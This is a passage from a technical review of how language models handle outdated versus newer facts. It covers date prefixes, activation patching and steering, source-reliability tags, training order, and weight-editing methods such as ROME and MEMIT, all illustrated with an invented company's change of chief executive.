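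Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give the older name because it appeared more often in training, as Petrie's name has in the Tarvold articles. Two patterns fit this idea. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which probably left the new holder little time to appear in the training data. Llama, which has the latest cutoff, also had many conflicts for changes from 2022 to 2024. But the researchers did not count how often either name appeared in any model's training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

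The conflicts also differed between models. Of 1,287 records that conflicted for at least one model before filtering, only six conflicted for all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193, while the two Qwen models shared 38. The researchers suggest that having training data of similar age matters more to this overlap than belonging to the same model family. But Mistral and Llama had more conflicts to begin with. As a share of the smaller set in each pair, the overlaps are about 37% and 18%, a much narrower gap.

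### Changing the preference inside the model

To find where the date affects the choice between names, Hossain and colleagues used activation patching, the method of copying activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the dated question and save the activations at the last token of the prompt, at one layer.
2. Run it on the undated question, but replace the activations at the same layer and position with the saved ones.
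3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the new name now scores higher.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers. Patching the best layer, which was in the last fifth of every network, switched the preference to the new name in 72 to 85% of conflicts. The number of neighbouring layers that worked nearly as well ranged from six in the Qwen models to fourteen in Mistral.

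High rates near the end of a network are expected, because the activations there almost determine the next token, so copying them nearly copies the answer from the dated run. The lack of any effect in earlier layers is more informative, since it means information about the date reaches the last token fairly late.

Patching uses a separate set of activations for each question. To see whether one general change would work, the researchers averaged the difference that the date made:

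$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,(h_{\text{dated}} - h_{\text{undated}})$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the last token, at the best layer for patching. They calculated one such direction for each kind of office, then added it to the activations for undated questions:

$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The control adds a random direction of the same length. The table shows how often each method switched the answer in a conflict to the new name.

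| Model | Conflicts | Date prefix | Edit along $\Delta$ | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61.4% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 78.2% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 79.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 80.5% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

The direction clearly mattered in the Qwen models, but in Mistral and Llama it beat a random direction by only 5 and 7 points, respectively. The high rates for random directions suggest that many conflicts were close to a tie.

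The researchers tested the edits in this table on the same records they had used to calculate the directions. In a stricter test on countries, companies and teams left out of that calculation, the edit switched 32 to 54% of conflicts. It also changed the preferred name in 15 to 22% of records that had no conflict.

$\Delta$ may not represent time in particular. The researchers built another direction from undated questions alone, by subtracting the average activations when a model preferred the old name from those when it preferred the new one, and it worked about as well. Patching also did not identify the best layer to edit. Adding $\Delta$ at the second or third layer, where patching had almost no effect, worked at least as well as adding it at the layer where patching worked best.

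#### Detecting conflicts automatically

In these tests, the researchers already knew which questions involved a conflict. A practical system would have to detect conflicts itself, so they trained a probe to predict them from the model's activations for an undated question. On subjects not seen in training, the probe's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random conflict above a random non-conflict, and guessing would score 0.5.

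An earlier version of the probe scored 0.60 to 0.69, but its training and test data included records about the same subjects. When the corrected probe was used to determine when to apply the edit, the preferred name switched to the new one in only 3 to 8% of conflicts. Hossain and colleagues treat detecting conflicts automatically as an unsolved problem. Adding a date to every question makes detection unnecessary, and this prefix left the preferred name unchanged in 93 to 98% of the non-conflict records they checked.

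### Other evidence that newer facts are stored

Nakshatri and colleagues tested whether models had stored a fact by asking about it in open-ended, multiple-choice and yes-or-no form. Their test set, evolveQA, covers facts that change over time. Between 23 and 55% of the open-ended responses were outdated, depending on the model and subject. When a model had given an outdated answer, it chose the right option in the multiple-choice version 45% of the time for questions about Amazon's cloud services, 41% for Microsoft's and 32% for disease outbreaks.

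They take this as evidence that the newer facts are stored but hard to recall. Some of the correct answers must be guesses, since with four options, for example, guessing alone would be right 25% of the time. A model could also choose sensibly without knowing the fact. If the options for how many regions offer a cloud service are four, five and seven, the largest number is probably the latest. Results were worse when the options included an outdated answer. On questions about Amazon's services, GPT-4.1-mini's multiple-choice accuracy was 63% overall but 48% when an outdated answer was among the options.

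Adding a date to evolveQA's open-ended questions changed accuracy by between −4.5 and +4.7 points, with no consistent benefit. Hossain and colleagues report a seemingly contradictory 61 to 81%, but only for conflicts, which they had selected because a date worked. Across all their records, a date raised the new name's share by 0.5 to 4.5 points, which is close to the evolveQA result. Specifying the topic more fully raised evolveQA accuracy by up to 11 points, so some of the outdated answers may come from vague questions rather than from how models handle time.

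A model can also get a dated question wrong because it never learned the fact. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models dated questions about countries, athletes, companies and other organisations. GPT-4o answered 72% correctly when the question gave a single date and 76% when it gave the start and end of a period. On questions that gave a period, a group of seven models averaged about 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organisations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that public sources contain little detailed dated information about the last three groups, such as changes of company personnel or transfers between sports clubs. If so, many of these errors come from gaps in what the models learned.

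They also tested whether a model would keep a correct answer when the prompt contained a passage from the wrong period. For example, one prompt asked who was US president in July 2007 and included a passage about Donald Trump's election in 2024. When the passage came from after the date in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72% to 57% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48% to 11%, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell by only six points. Dates in the passages helped somewhat. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 15% of the time when the dates were included and 40% of the time when the researchers removed them.

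#### How precisely models link facts to dates

*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) examined the link between a fact and its dates more closely. Its test set, TimeStress, has 2,003 well-known facts that were true for more than three years and stopped being true before 2021. The test keeps the name fixed and changes the date, rather than comparing two names for the same date. A model should give "Barack Obama" a higher probability after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998.

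The five best of 18 models favoured the correct date in 72 to 83% of comparisons. On average, the answer's probability was highest for dates when the fact was true and fell gradually for earlier and later dates. Most models evidently link facts to dates, though loosely.

Few of these links were fully reliable. The best model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts, though Khodja and colleagues report 11% in the published version of the paper. This standard is very strict because each fact has about 270 comparisons. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right for only about 7% of the facts.

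Even for facts on which a model chose correctly in at least 95% of comparisons, 9% of the wrong dates it preferred were far from the midpoint of the period when the fact was true, by at least three times the length of that period. For a president who served eight years, that is at least 24 years from the middle of the presidency. Adding a month or day also caused errors. When one of the five most reliable models had a perfect score for a fact with one date format, such as years alone, it failed with another format 38% of the time on average. A model that had stored a start and an end date and compared them properly would make neither kind of error.

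### Are changeable facts easier to override?

In 2024, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether a model that has stored several answers to a question is more likely to adopt a new one from the prompt. Marjanović and colleagues found that changeable facts were harder to override than fixed ones on DYNAMICQA, a test set they created, while Fierro and colleagues found them easier to override on a test set called MULAN.

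Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies and got broadly the same results. They then applied each study's method to the other's facts.

The MULAN method starts with facts that a model already recalls correctly and confidently. It then prompts the model to imagine that a substitute answer is true and to complete a sentence about the fact. The update success rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the substitute answer.

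The DYNAMICQA method measures how far a passage with a substitute answer shifts the model's responses. The researchers sample ten answers without the passage and ten with it, then group answers that mean the same thing. The score is

$$CP = \frac{1}{RU}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{KL}(p_r, p_u)$$

where $R$ and $U$ are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, and $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the average token probabilities for a group. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so a higher score means a larger shift, though not necessarily towards the passage's answer.

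The researchers applied both methods to both sets of facts for only one model, Llama-2 Chat.

| Facts | Measure | Changeable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULAN | Update success | 52.4% | 38.7% |
| MULAN | Shift in responses | 7.12 | 5.95 |
| DYNAMICQA | Update success | 26.6% | 44.3% |
| DYNAMICQA | Shift in responses | 6.61 | 6.86 |

By both measures, changeable facts appear easier to override in the MULAN data and harder to override in the DYNAMICQA data. Most of the other models showed the same pattern on the measures used to test them. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the choice of facts.

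MULAN classifies a fact as changeable if it belongs to a type that normally changes, such as who holds an office. DYNAMICQA classifies facts by how often Wikipedia editors changed the answer. But editors also correct mistakes and substitute synonyms, and 1,369 of its 2,495 supposedly changeable facts had an edit count of only two, one more than the fixed facts. Some concern a film's director, who does not normally change once the film is out. MULAN's classification is much closer to what "changeable" should mean, so its result deserves more weight.

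That result does not hold for every model. Dey and colleagues also ran the MULAN test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The version with 4 billion parameters accepted the substitute answer for 47% of changeable facts and 38% of fixed ones. With 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, the difference was less than one percentage point. Changeable facts may therefore be somewhat easier to override only in some models. The test also uses a prompt that asks the model to imagine something, which does not show what the model would do with a dated news article.

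### What a successful date prefix shows

When a date prefix reliably changes the answer from Petrie to Haddad, the model must have stored a link between Haddad and the later date, because the prefix contains no name. The change also shows that the model did not treat the undated question as a question about that later date. One way to picture this is as an average over the years $t$ that the question might be about:

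$$P(\text{Haddad} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{question})\,P(\text{Haddad} \mid \text{question}, t)$$

Suppose a model gives Haddad a probability of 0.9 when asked who the chief executive was in 2025, and 0 when asked about earlier years. If it answers the undated question "Who is the chief executive?" by weighting each year by its number of Tarvold articles, 2025 gets a weight of 1/17, and Haddad's probability is only about 0.05. A reader who takes the question to mean "now" puts nearly all the weight on the latest year. A real model may not calculate anything like this sum, but next-token training does little to make it weight the years as that reader does.

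The clearest example comes from Zhao and Zhu's invented biographies, because the training data is known exactly. After training on shuffled records, their smallest model correctly answered nearly all questions that included a date, but usually missed the latest value when the question had no date. Some notion of the present does not prevent this error, since base models whose verb tenses fitted a recent year still mostly gave older facts.

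A correct answer after a date prefix does not show that the model can identify the latest fact. Given a date in 2013, a model can correctly name Hollande as France's president without any information about who holds the office now. To answer the undated question, it would also have to select the right year, and telling the larger models to give the current fact usually did not make them do that. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so chat models might respond better.

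A failed prefix is harder to interpret. The model may never have stored the newer fact, or it may have learned Haddad's name from a copy of the article without its dateline, in which case "As of March 2025" would have no stored date to match.

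## Learning which training documents to believe

Besides dates, a reader can use a source's reliability to choose between conflicting documents. A reader who knew that a certain trade paper checks its facts would give more weight to its one article about Samir Haddad than to a dozen copied listings that name Joan Petrie. In several experiments, language models also learned more from some documents than from others, even though next-token training has no term for reliability or time.

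A model "believes" a document here if it answers related questions as if the document were true. A model can learn to reproduce a document without believing it.

### Random tags as source labels

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) invented two sources, one of them reliable. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". Some training texts were definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers about the alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two tags to mark its source, and the tags were random six-character strings so that they had no meaning from pretraining.

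The fine-tuning had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and questions together. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the second tag never did, so an alias defined as Socrates might have answers that could not be true of him.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for other people, again with the two tags. This stage had no questions, so only the tags suggested which definitions to rely on.

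The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. The model, Pythia-2.8B, did better on aliases whose definitions had the first tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groupings of people. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*. The first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed it to.

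The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict the text of both about equally well, but it made less use of the second kind when answering questions. The gap between the two kinds was larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, though overall accuracy on that question was lower.

#### What changes the size of the effect

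Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Larger models have learned more about the people involved, and the task requires this knowledge because a model can't detect a false definition involving Socrates without having learned something about him. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. Results for T5-3B were much less clear, and the two-stage test showed no effect on one of the two datasets.

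Increasing the batch size, the number of texts used in each adjustment of the weights, weakened the effect, which practically disappeared when each batch held the whole dataset. Overall accuracy also fell, so the larger batches may simply have made the model learn less.

When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only if the definition put the name last, after the alias. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

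The tags influenced the model even when they were not perfectly reliable. When 95% of the definitions with the first tag were true and 95% of those with the second were false, the model relied more on the first tag's few false definitions than on the second tag's few true ones. When only half of the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags.

This last result is the closest the study comes to one trusted document contradicting several others. For each alias, the model had one definition and five questions with answers, and a false definition with the trusted tag contradicted the answers. The conflict was indirect, however, because the answers gave facts such as a century of birth or an occupation, and only the definition gave a name. Sixteen articles that call Petrie the chief executive contradict the article about Haddad much more directly.

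A further experiment suggests that a trusted label matters less when other texts already settle the question. The researchers trained a very small model from scratch on a number puzzle and found a weak version of the effect with 12 training questions per alias. With more questions per alias, accuracy rose to about 99%, and correct definitions no longer made a difference.

#### The unfamiliar tag

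In the second stage, the researchers included some definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. This result does not fit the simple explanation that the model learned to rely on the reliable tag.

The unfamiliar third tag did better than the reliable first tag. If the first stage had only taught the model to discount the second tag, the other two should have done about equally well. The researchers have no explanation. When they combined both stages into one, definitions with the reliable tag did better than those with the unfamiliar one. The safest reading of the two-stage result is that the model learned a difference between two sources. The result does not show that a good record makes a source more persuasive than having no record.

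### How a tag could affect learning

One proposed explanation concerns gradients. A small training step on a definition changes the loss on a related question by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{definition}} \cdot g_{\text{question}}$$

where $\eta$ is again the learning rate and the two $g$ terms are the gradients of the loss on the definition and on the question. If the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without any effect on the answer.

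Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between these gradients for the second-stage aliases after the first stage, before the model had seen their definitions. The gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, so the first stage had already put the weights in a state where those definitions would affect the answers more.

Why training produces this alignment is an open question. One theory is that the randomness of small batches favours weights at which different texts have similar gradients. The effect was weaker with large batches, which fits that theory, but this could also be because large batches made the model learn less overall. Another measure of similarity, the squared distance between gradients, showed either no difference or the opposite one, possibly because the gradients for reliable definitions were longer.

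The second proposed explanation is that the model may store definitions with different tags in slightly different places, then learn in the first stage to retrieve answers mainly from one of those places. To look for evidence of this, the researchers trained a probe to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's activations during a question. The probe failed with the standard word order, in which the tag comes first, but succeeded when the tag came after the alias.

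Implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so the model probably doesn't need to look up the tag when it answers. If the same is true of ordinary source labels, a model could learn more from the trade paper's article and give Haddad's name without storing a usable record of where the name came from.

#### Later work and larger models

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes implicit meta-learning as inference to the best explanation. The model is trained on many answers that agree with one source and contradict another, and the sources' reliability best explains this pattern. This account reinterprets the earlier results, including similar ones by Berglund and colleagues from 2023, without adding a new test. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a model larger than Llama-2-7B, so the effect is known to grow with model size only up to 7 billion parameters.

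In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), placing each document's web address before its text made pretraining more efficient. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked equally well. As with the random tags, the wording of a label apparently doesn't matter as long as the label groups documents together.

The paper suggests that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise what it learns better, without any information about quality. The results are average scores on ten general tasks, which cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Neither explanation would imply that the model favours the better source when two documents conflict.

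### Style and agreement with other documents

Li and colleagues designed experiments around conflicting texts and found that models favour formal ones. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two incompatible versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Five texts in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second, so neither had a majority. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all ten texts about each person, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of each version.

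The preference score is the share of conflicts in which the first style's version was more probable. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Styles in conflict | All five kinds of fact | Birth dates only |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |
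| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% |

Birth dates account for much of the preference in this test. The results for each kind of fact also depended on the wording of the test statements. When the researchers wrote the statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of conflicts with the novel version, but its score fell to 57.0% on birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% on fields of study. The overall preference for formal text seems reliable, but the differences between kinds of fact seem unreliable.

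Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, scored 57.2% and 60.1%.

Li and colleagues explain these preferences by how often each kind of text agrees with the majority of other documents. They propose that a model learns during pretraining that newspapers agree more often than novels do, and then learns more from a new text that looks like a newspaper.

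To test this idea, researchers added invented people to the fine-tuning data. For each person, neutral texts written in neither style supported either the newspaper version or the novel version. When the neutral texts supported newspapers and novels equally often, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported the novels nine times out of ten, the model came to prefer novels. A modest amount of fine-tuning could therefore undo a preference from pretraining, at least for invented biographies.

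### The volume-number test

The experiment that comes closest to publication dates used what Li and colleagues call "source time". Each labelled text began with the same newspaper name and a volume number, as in "According to Global News (Vol. 412)". The volume numbers were random, but below 1,000 in one group of texts and above 1,000 in the other.

The training data covered two sets of invented people. For each person in the evidence set, it included one text from each group, with conflicting facts, plus neutral texts with no volume number. Most of the neutral texts agreed with one of the groups. For each person in the test set, it included only the two conflicting texts. Nothing written about the test people favoured either version, so the model could only have learned a preference from the evidence set.

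The more often the neutral texts supported a group in the evidence set, the more often the model favoured that group's facts about the test people. Li and colleagues found the same when they gave the two groups different newspaper names instead of numbers. With names, the score stayed near 50% when support was equal. When support was nine to one, the preference took about ten passes through the data to develop fully.

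An ordered label can therefore guide what a model believes about facts that have only one text on each side. But the model learned that neutral texts usually support one group of numbers. In the case Li and colleagues describe, they supported the group below 1,000. If lower volume numbers mean earlier issues, the model learned to favour the older source.

The test also doesn't show that the model compared numbers by size. Li and colleagues describe the task as a comparison with 1,000, but the model could have done it by counting digits, because every number above 1,000 has at least four digits and every number below it has at most three. A model that had learned a rule about order would also favor one of volumes 1,200 and 1,800 over the other, which the researchers did not test. To teach a model that the later volume wins, the training data would have to make the same volume right when it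 contradicts an earlier one and wrong when it contradicts a later one.

Under the majority explanation, a model learns to rely on documents that others confirm. But soon after a handover, most documents still name the previous chief executive. If the training data contains many recent changes like the one at Tarvold Pumps, the model could learn that late documents usually disagree with the majority. A date label might then make it less likely to believe the article about Haddad. Whether this happens in real training data would depend on how quickly new documents outnumber the old ones and how much of the data concerns facts that don't change.

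*Engram Injection* (2026) tests a label for order more directly, using 25 pairs of old and new facts stored in an adapter. The score below is the share of cases in which the model gave a higher probability to the fact appropriate to the time, for times after and before the change. The margin loss is an extra training term that rewards the model for preferring the appropriate answer.

| Training | New fact preferred after the change | Old fact preferred before it |
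|---|---|---|
| Order tag only | 30% | 76% |
| Margin loss only | 82% | 72% |
| Both | 79% | 88% |

With the tag alone, the model still preferred the older fact in most cases. Explicit training to prefer the newer fact overcame this, but it is uncertain whether the tag added anything, because the first two rows come from only two runs each. With 100 pairs, combining the tag with explicit training reached 95% and 99%. These tests used times that had appeared in training, so they do not show that the model would prefer the newest fact at a later time.

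### When the outdated documents agree with one another

Models trained on contradictory answers sometimes favour the correct one even when both are equally common. Krestnikov (2026, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*) examined when this happens by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

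In one version, the errors were random. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the errors the generator could have produced. The smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. In another version, every error followed the same false rule, such as a repeated mistake in factoring. The correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, or close to 50% after an adjustment for length.

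Consistent errors thus gave the models no basis for favouring the truth. The outdated articles are consistent in this way, because all sixteen name Petrie. The pattern has exceptions, since one of Krestnikov's other false rules did lose probability to the correct answer, and mathematical problems differ from news. Still, these results don't suggest that training would filter out an old fact merely because it is no longer true.

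Krestnikov's study also shows that comparing only two answers can mislead. For the same 86-million-parameter model and random errors, the correct solution beat the particular error in the training data 87.4% of the time, which seems like a much stronger preference than 59.0%. Suppose ten articles name Haddad and ten others each name a different person. A model that only copied these frequencies would give Haddad 50% and each rival 5%, so he would beat any one rival by a large margin. The Tarvold example avoids this problem because all the older articles give the same name.

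### What the order of training leaves behind

Training order could also serve as a cue, since models hold some information about when they learned things. *Fresh in memory*, the study that fine-tuned a model on six sets of people in sequence, also tested whether a model could use this information itself. The researchers fine-tuned a model on two sets in sequence, then trained it to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that extra training, compared with 50% for guessing.

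The model needed special training to report the stage, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use this information in ordinary answers. They also didn't train on contradictory statements in different stages, which they suggest for future work.

The signal is also less useful for a case like Tarvold because it partly reflects the amount of training. When one set got 15 passes instead of 5, the model's activations for that set moved further towards the "recent" end, and the researchers expect that a large enough difference could reverse the order. A fact that appears in sixteen old articles might therefore look more recent than it is.

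Second, the accuracy of about 90% is for distinguishing between people who appeared in different training stages. In a separate test, every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each. A probe then identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data erased this signal completely. The second test is the better guide here because the articles about Petrie and Haddad concern the same company.

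The main results also hold for three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Separate runs with different aliases produced nearly parallel directions for training order, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

#### Recency or lower loss

A simpler explanation is that a model predicts recently learned material better, and the probe detects this difference in accuracy. The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* raised this possibility after an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, the main model in *Fresh in memory*. A linear formula applied to the model's activations could predict the score the model had given to the correct next token. In most layers in the second half of the network, the formula explained over 60% of the variation in that score.

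Language models tend to have lower loss on text they saw recently in training. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) explains how researchers can use this to detect copied models. It reports the loss at successive points in one training run for batches of text from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At step 80,000, the batch from step 75,000 had the lowest loss, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. The batch from step 100,000, which the model had not yet seen, had the highest. A model trained on the same kind of text in a different order showed no such pattern.

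The differences are small, but they add up over many texts. A 2025 test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues, described by Potts, compares the order of one model's training data with the probabilities a second model assigns to that data. A correlation is evidence that the second model derives from the first.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to rule out the simpler explanation by matching early and late aliases before training the probe. They matched on six properties of the activations, such as their overall size, and separately on seven properties of the model's scores for the next token, such as how evenly it spread its probability. Matching on either group noticeably lowered accuracy at only two of the last ten token positions, but matching on how varied and uncertain the model's continuations were lowered it by several percentage points at most positions.

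A difference in confidence therefore explains some of the signal but probably not all of it. Confidence also differs from loss, since a model can be confident and wrong, and the lists of matched statistics do not include the probability of the correct answer. The signal survived thirty passes of mixed training, but a difference in loss could survive that too. Potts reports that the order of training data remains detectable from probabilities even after further training on a shuffled version of the same data.

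#### Why later text does not always leave a stronger trace

The advantage of recent text also depends on the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured how much a single copy of a document raised the document's log-probability per token in OLMo 2 models, compared with a model that had not seen the copy.

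| Position of the copy | Highest gain | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 in both rows, so at the end of training, a document from early in the run was about as detectable as one from much later. Early copies left a larger trace than late copies did, but most of it had faded by then, while most of the late copies' trace remained.

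For this reason, placing the article about Haddad late in a normal training run would not necessarily give it more influence on the model. Late placement could have a much stronger effect in *Fresh in memory*, where the learning rate stayed constant.

### Which cues affect what a model believes

A trace of training order in a model does not necessarily affect its answers, but the order itself clearly can. Ending training with recent records in chronological order led one of Zhao and Zhu's models to answer undated questions with the latest value. In four separate runs of their smallest model, chronological training also reduced the steps needed to update a changing fact by 44 to 52%.

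Training order can also change answers in unhelpful ways. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned facts one after another from repeated statements. For some earlier facts, the model could no longer answer any test question, although it kept about 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability. About the same share of the wrong answers gave the most recently learned fact. A model that gave Haddad's name because of this interference from the latest training might also give it when asked about some other company.

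The table compares the five cues by their effect on a model's answers after training.

| Cue | What experiments have found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of supporting texts | Models recall facts better the more often they appear | How many texts a more reliable one can outweigh |
| Style | The formal version wins about 60% of even conflicts | Whether it matters against a clear majority |
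| Source label | Models learn more from a source that other texts have confirmed | Whether one labelled text can outweigh many others |
| Training order | The last value trained can become the answer to undated questions | How much order matters in a normal, shuffled run |
| Date | Models link each answer to its year | Whether a later date alone makes a model favour a document |

The first row has the broadest support from ordinary pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appeared in the training data strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, across many languages and from early in training. Frequent facts may also be easier to recall for other reasons, but the mathematics of next-token loss predicts the same pattern.

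The best evidence that models learn a rule that carries over to new facts comes from the two experiments with source labels, one using tags and the other newspaper names. In both, though, each new fact had at most one text on each side. Neither experiment tested a trusted source against a large majority on the same question, which is the situation with the article about Haddad.

Results from prompts are a poor guide to how dates and source labels work in training. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models resolved conflicts in the prompt more reliably when they had to follow the most recent source than the one labelled as more reliable. With training data, the evidence is currently stronger for source labels than for dates. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models' stated source preferences often differ from the sources they follow in a prompt, so asking a model which sources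 it trusts would not establish what it has learned from them.

If documents from some years agreed with the rest of the training data more often than documents from others, a model could use the publication date as a source label. It might then favour documents dated 2025 over those dated 2019 without having learned that 2025 is later. Testing it on dates outside the training range would help to show whether it had learned the order of years, because a model that had only learned which years to rely on would have no basis for preferring 2031 to 2030.

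## Changing a stored fact without losing its history

A developer who wants an existing model to name Samir Haddad can change its weights directly, train it on more text, or connect it to an external store of facts. If the 2025 article reports a change, the model should still name Joan Petrie when asked about 2020.

The usual definition of knowledge editing does not cover that second answer. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit as replacing the object. A good edit makes the model give the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and leaves unrelated answers alone. The fact that Petrie ran Tarvold Pumps in 2020 is neither the new answer nor unrelated to it, so none of these criteria applies.

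### How a direct weight edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing. It first uses causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact. The researchers run a prompt normally, then add noise to the tokens of the subject's name so that the model loses the answer. They restore one internal activation at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

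$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{answer})$$

In the early and middle layers, the largest effects occur at the last token of the subject's name and come from the MLPs, the parts of a network that process each token separately. When *PRISM Edit* repeated the tracing on 500 dated facts in LLaMA-3-8B, the effect peaked at 0.549 in layer 4.

ROME treats one matrix in such an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns keys into values, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the last token of "Tarvold Pumps". ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Haddad", then changes the matrix so that this key produces this value. In the model GPT-J, it does this in layer 6 by default, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). The change has the form

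$$\Delta = (v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top, \qquad u^\top k_* = 1$$

For any other key $k$, the output changes by $(u^\top k)(v_* - Wk_*)$. ROME chooses $u$ using statistics on many other subjects' keys, so that $u^\top k$ is small for most of them and their facts are preserved. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less selective. On GPT-J, it always produced the new answer but got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong.

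This selectivity doesn't preserve Petrie as the answer for 2020, because a question about Tarvold in 2020 has almost the same key as one about Tarvold in 2025. If $u^\top k$ is 0.95 for the 2020 question, it receives 95% of the change. If the date comes after the company's name, the two keys are identical, since these models compute a token's activations only from that token and the ones before it.

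*PRISM Edit* found that even when the date came before the subject, the activations at the subject's last token for different dates had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 across layers 4 to 8. It concludes that no edit at this site can write different values for different dates. This is a little too strong, because two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.97 are still about 0.24 apart. A large enough change could separate them, though it would risk disturbing other facts.

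MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit also limits the change to directions that should not affect a chosen set of other facts. Like ROME, both methods make the change at the subject's name.

### Asking for the old answer as well

In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a test called AToKe to measure the damage. They took facts with start and end years from YAGO, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia, and arranged them in chains, such as the successive US presidents. They kept 8,820 chains from which GPT-J could recall at least one fact, and started each chain at the latest fact GPT-J recalled. They added an invented future fact to the end of each chain so that newer models would still have something to learn.

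After an edit that changes the president from Barack Obama to Donald Trump, the test questions are who was president from 2017 to 2021, who is president now, who was president from 2009 to 2017, and who was president in the previous term. The table shows the share of correct answers after a single edit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | New fact, period given | New fact, "current" | Old fact, period given | Old fact, "previous" |
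|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| MEMIT | 0.997 | 0.753 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| ROME with METO | 1.000 | 0.789 | 0.203 | 0.163 |
| MEMIT with METO | 0.864 | 0.741 | 0.303 | 0.243 |

ROME and MEMIT almost always installed the new fact, but the edited models correctly answered only about 2% of the questions about the old one. Yin and colleagues had included the period in the sentence they edited, but this didn't confine the edit to that period.

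The main results don't include a score for the unedited GPT-J, so they don't show how far editing lowered the historical score. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, later scored only 0.179 on the old facts before any editing. But GPT-J had recalled each old fact in some form when the researchers built the test, so a score near 0.02 after editing still suggests a large loss.

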